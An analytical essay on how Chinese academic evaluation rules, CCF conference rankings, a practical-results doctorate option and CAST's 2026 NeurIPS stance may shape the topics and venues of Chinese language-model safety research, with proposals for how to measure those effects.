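Suppose mainland universities published ten papers on language-model safety in 2019, of which four were quick papers (benchmarks, datasets or attacks), and 600 in 2025, of which 300 were quick papers. In this invented example, the share of quick papers rises from 40% to 50%. But four out of ten is compatible with an underlying share anywhere between about 12% and 74%, so nobody could tell whether the underlying share had risen or fallen.

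A better count for 2019 would not solve the problem, because too much else changed soon afterwards. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and China published its draft rules for generative AI five months later. Companies then released new models every few months, which gave researchers more to test. If the reform had cut the number of benchmarks by a third while demand for them rose fivefold, the total would still have risen sharply.

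Attacks on image classifiers are one older safety topic that a researcher could track before and after the reform, because Chinese groups were publishing on them well before 2020. However, much of this work appeared at computer vision conferences, and the reform did not change the credit researchers receive for those papers. Many of these researchers have also moved on to chatbots for reasons unrelated to promotion.

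Comparing departments that changed their rules at different times would be better. If one dropped its two-paper requirement in 2021 and another in 2024, ChatGPT and the new regulations would have affected both, so any difference between their students in the intervening years would be better evidence of the rule's effect. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* measures topic choice by sorting each academic's papers into clusters and labelling each cluster as continued, new or abandoned, depending on whether the person worked on it both before and after tenure, only after, or only before. The same labels would work for a change in degree rules, but they would miss a student who went from writing a deception benchmark to spending two years on how deception arises, because the topic is the same. Someone would also have to sort the papers by type.

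### Rules, files and careers

Without such a study, written rules are the easiest evidence to collect. To show a change, a researcher needs two dated versions of the same department's rules, one from before the reform and one from after. The Shanghai Jiao Tong document shows that the computer science department made its CCF requirement stricter, but this happened before the reform and so can't be an effect of it.

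According to the undated Lanzhou University page, ordinary SCI papers still count towards a doctorate, which is mild evidence against a thorough change there. The rules for master's students are more flexible. They can apparently skip the publication requirement if they run a project for the laboratory or take on a paper it assigns, and also meet the college's own rules. A master's student might therefore be able to graduate by keeping a safety test up to date. Without an earlier version of the page, outsiders can't tell whether this option resulted from the reform or predates it.

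Published rules can also mislead. *The role of Web of Science publications in China's tenure system* warned that the policies universities make public may put more or less weight on research than the ones they keep confidential.

Promotion files would be better evidence. For example, an associate professor with ten benchmark papers and two slow studies might be able to submit only five representative works. If safety researchers regularly submit their slow studies and leave benchmarks out, they must believe that the committee values slow work more. Comparing successful and unsuccessful files would then show whether they were right. The files would also show how often anyone submits a tool, a patch or a maintained dataset instead of a paper. Nobody appears to have collected such files for AI safety.

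Researchers' careers are the strongest indirect evidence, but this evidence takes the longest to appear. Someone who joined a university in autumn 2020 on a six-year contract faces tenure review in 2026, and is among the first to have worked under the reformed rules for the whole contract. Very few of these people were working on language-model safety when they started, although some have taken it up since. A doctoral student who enrolled in 2021, graduated in 2026 and then found a six-year post would not face that review until about 2032. A fair study would have to include researchers who left for companies or gave up research, since some of them may have taken a risk on a long project that did not work out.

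The remaining evidence is a handful of cases, some of which suggest that the reforms changed what researchers study and some that they didn't. Someone who thinks the reforms worked could cite Peking University's theoretical paper on why models resist alignment, or the interpretability papers of March 2026. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a paper led by Peking University that the newsletter AI Safety in China noted in late 2025, is also broader than a quick benchmark. A sceptic could cite PACEbench from the same issue of the newsletter, Beihang's DeceptionBench, or Peking University's publicity about its professors' paper totals.

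These cases provide little evidence about whether the reforms changed what researchers chose to study. Yang Yaodong's group released both BeaverTails and the theoretical paper years after the reform, so the reform can hardly explain why one was a dataset and the other theory.

### Three changes to watch

Three later changes are easier to study than the 2020 reform because they are narrower and have clear dates. The main risk is mistaking a change of venue for a change of topic. A team that sends a finished interpretability study to ICLR instead of NeurIPS has changed only the venue, but the rules have changed its topic if it drops the study to write a chatbot test that will earn credit sooner.

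| Change | Safety researchers affected | Expected effect on venue | Expected effect on the work | When it could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR rises to A | Students and staff whose credit follows the 2026 CCF list | More papers at ICLR | Slightly more short projects | Venue in early 2027, work from 2028 |
| Doctorates for practical results | Engineering candidates who build safety tools | Fewer conference papers | More working tools and defences | About 2029 |
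| CAST refuses NeurIPS 2026 papers | Applicants to CAST projects | Fewer papers at NeurIPS | Almost none in the first year | Venue at the end of 2026 |

### ICLR goes up and IJCAI goes down

ICLR accepts much the same kinds of safety paper as NeurIPS and ICML, so its new grade gives researchers no obvious reason to change subject, but it does add an A-ranked deadline. On the 2026 dates that Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists, a language-model researcher who missed the AAAI deadline on 28 July would, without ICLR, have waited more than five months for the next A-ranked AI conference deadline, ACL's in early January. ICLR's paper deadline of 25 September cuts the longest gap in the year to a little over three months. An extra deadline helps researchers whose work is nearly finished, so if the new grade affects what they study at all, it should favour short projects.

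The reforms' effect on where researchers publish should appear first. ICLR releases its reviews on 5 November 2026, but counting Chinese papers requires author affiliations, which become public after the decisions in early 2027. As a baseline, 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變* (2026) reports that mainland China accounted for 43.7% of the 5,356 papers accepted for the 2026 meeting and the United States for 31.9%.

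A rise above 43.7% would be hard to interpret. Raw numbers would be even harder to interpret, because ICLR was growing rapidly without an A rating. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* shows submissions rising from 7,304 in 2024 to about 11,700 in 2025, and ICLR counted 19,525 for 2026. The new limits on submissions per author tend to lower the number, especially for students who have never published there. The NeurIPS dispute also complicates the comparison, since a Chinese team that stayed away from NeurIPS in May may have sent the same paper to ICLR in September.

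The Jiao Tong security department could offer a much cleaner test, if it still applies the CCF list in force when a student was admitted. Students admitted in 2025 and 2026 would get different credit for an ICLR paper but have the same supervisors, chips and regulations. If the newer students sent more papers to ICLR but worked on the same topics, the change in ICLR's grade would have affected only where they submitted. The sample would be small, and the 2026 students will need until about 2028 to produce enough papers to compare.

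IJCAI has fallen to B in the CCF's rankings, but the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 reports in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) that Chinese authors sent the 2026 conference more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of all submissions. The site concluded that people may have overestimated the CCF's influence on where Chinese researchers submit.

That conclusion doesn't follow. IJCAI's deadline was 19 January, and the available copies of the new CCF list date from March. Unless news of the downgrade leaked early, researchers thought they were submitting to an A-ranked conference. The report also gave no Chinese total for an earlier year. The first real test will be the August 2027 meeting in Kyoto. If Chinese submissions don't fall then, the site's view will be much more plausible.

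The report contains one sign that researchers respond quickly to incentives. IJCAI charged $100 for each submission an author appeared on beyond the first. The share of papers with no author on another submission rose to 40%, from 25% in earlier years, and no corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, where eight or more had been common. The small fee seems to have changed how many papers people submitted. It is unknown whether they wrote fewer papers or sent the rest elsewhere. The published breakdown by subject has no category for safety, so it can't show whether the fee affected the topics they chose.

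### Doctorates for practical results

Of these changes, only the option to defend a working system instead of a thesis should affect what researchers study more than where they publish. An engineering candidate could spend four years building a system that detects when an AI agent has been hijacked, install it at a company, and defend the system itself. The law does little for students of interpretability or theory, who have no machine or software to demonstrate.

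If the option works, more engineering candidates should produce tools and defences and keep them running at least until they defend their work for the degree. That would help with upkeep, which Flames lacked. A student who enrolled in autumn 2025, the first autumn after the law took effect, would finish in 2029 if the degree took four years. Some students who were already enrolled may switch to the option and finish sooner.

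Universities' records of what candidates defended would be better evidence of this effect than conference papers. A tool without a paper would not appear in Concordia's database, and a fall in papers from an engineering school could be mistaken for a loss of interest in safety. Someone would also need to ask who chose each candidate's problem. A company that hosts a doctoral project may want a filter that satisfies the regulator, in which case the degree rule would have made the project possible but the company would have chosen its subject.

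### CAST and the NeurIPS papers of 2026

CAST's refusal affects fewer people than the headlines suggested. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reported that CAST explained its position again at the end of March. CAST still accepts NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier as representative works in its own projects. Researchers with 2026 papers can ask the national society for their discipline to assess those papers, and CAST will accept the result. It left the rule for 2027 onwards open. It also said that other institutions could decide for themselves, so a student whose university rates NeurIPS as an A conference loses nothing under this policy.

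An assistant professor who hopes for a CAST talent award has more to worry about. The CCF, which would probably assess a computing paper, had asked researchers not to submit to NeurIPS. Global Times reported that the China Society of Image and Graphics, which might assess a computer vision paper, had also objected strongly. Neither society would necessarily hold a NeurIPS paper against an individual author, but a cautious researcher might avoid submitting one.

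Some researchers seem to have been more cautious than CAST's rules required. CAST said it would not interfere with submissions or attach any political meaning to them. Yet a Chinese scientist who had helped run past NeurIPS reviews told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, fearing that it would seem "politically incorrect" and damage their careers (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). Another researcher was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked under different constraints. Both accounts are anonymous and concern where to send a paper rather than what to study.

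CAST's refusal came too late for most teams to change topics in 2026. They had about six weeks before the paper deadline, which was enough time to choose another conference but rarely enough to drop one study and finish another. If the number of Chinese safety papers fell at NeurIPS and rose by a similar amount at ICLR or AAAI, the policy would have moved finished work to other conferences. The comparison should include the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, because few other A-ranked conferences have a track designed for benchmarks.

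NeurIPS meets from 6 to 12 December, so it should be possible to count papers by country by the end of the year. The Wire China cited an analysis by AI World, an industry tracker, in which China overtook the United States in papers at the 2025 meeting and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. A sharp fall from that level would be easy to see. The boycott was not total, as the invited speakers include Liu Tie-Yan, president of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) described him as the first person to give an invited talk in the main programme while employed at a mainland university or research institute.

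A lasting dispute could eventually affect which topics safety researchers choose. The scientist who spoke to The Wire China said that CAST and other national bodies have asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the conferences more competitive. If one of these conferences earned an A, and its reviewers cared more about compliance with Chinese content rules than NeurIPS reviewers do, safety researchers who needed the credit would have a reason to write different papers. Comparing their work before and after the new grade could show whether they did.
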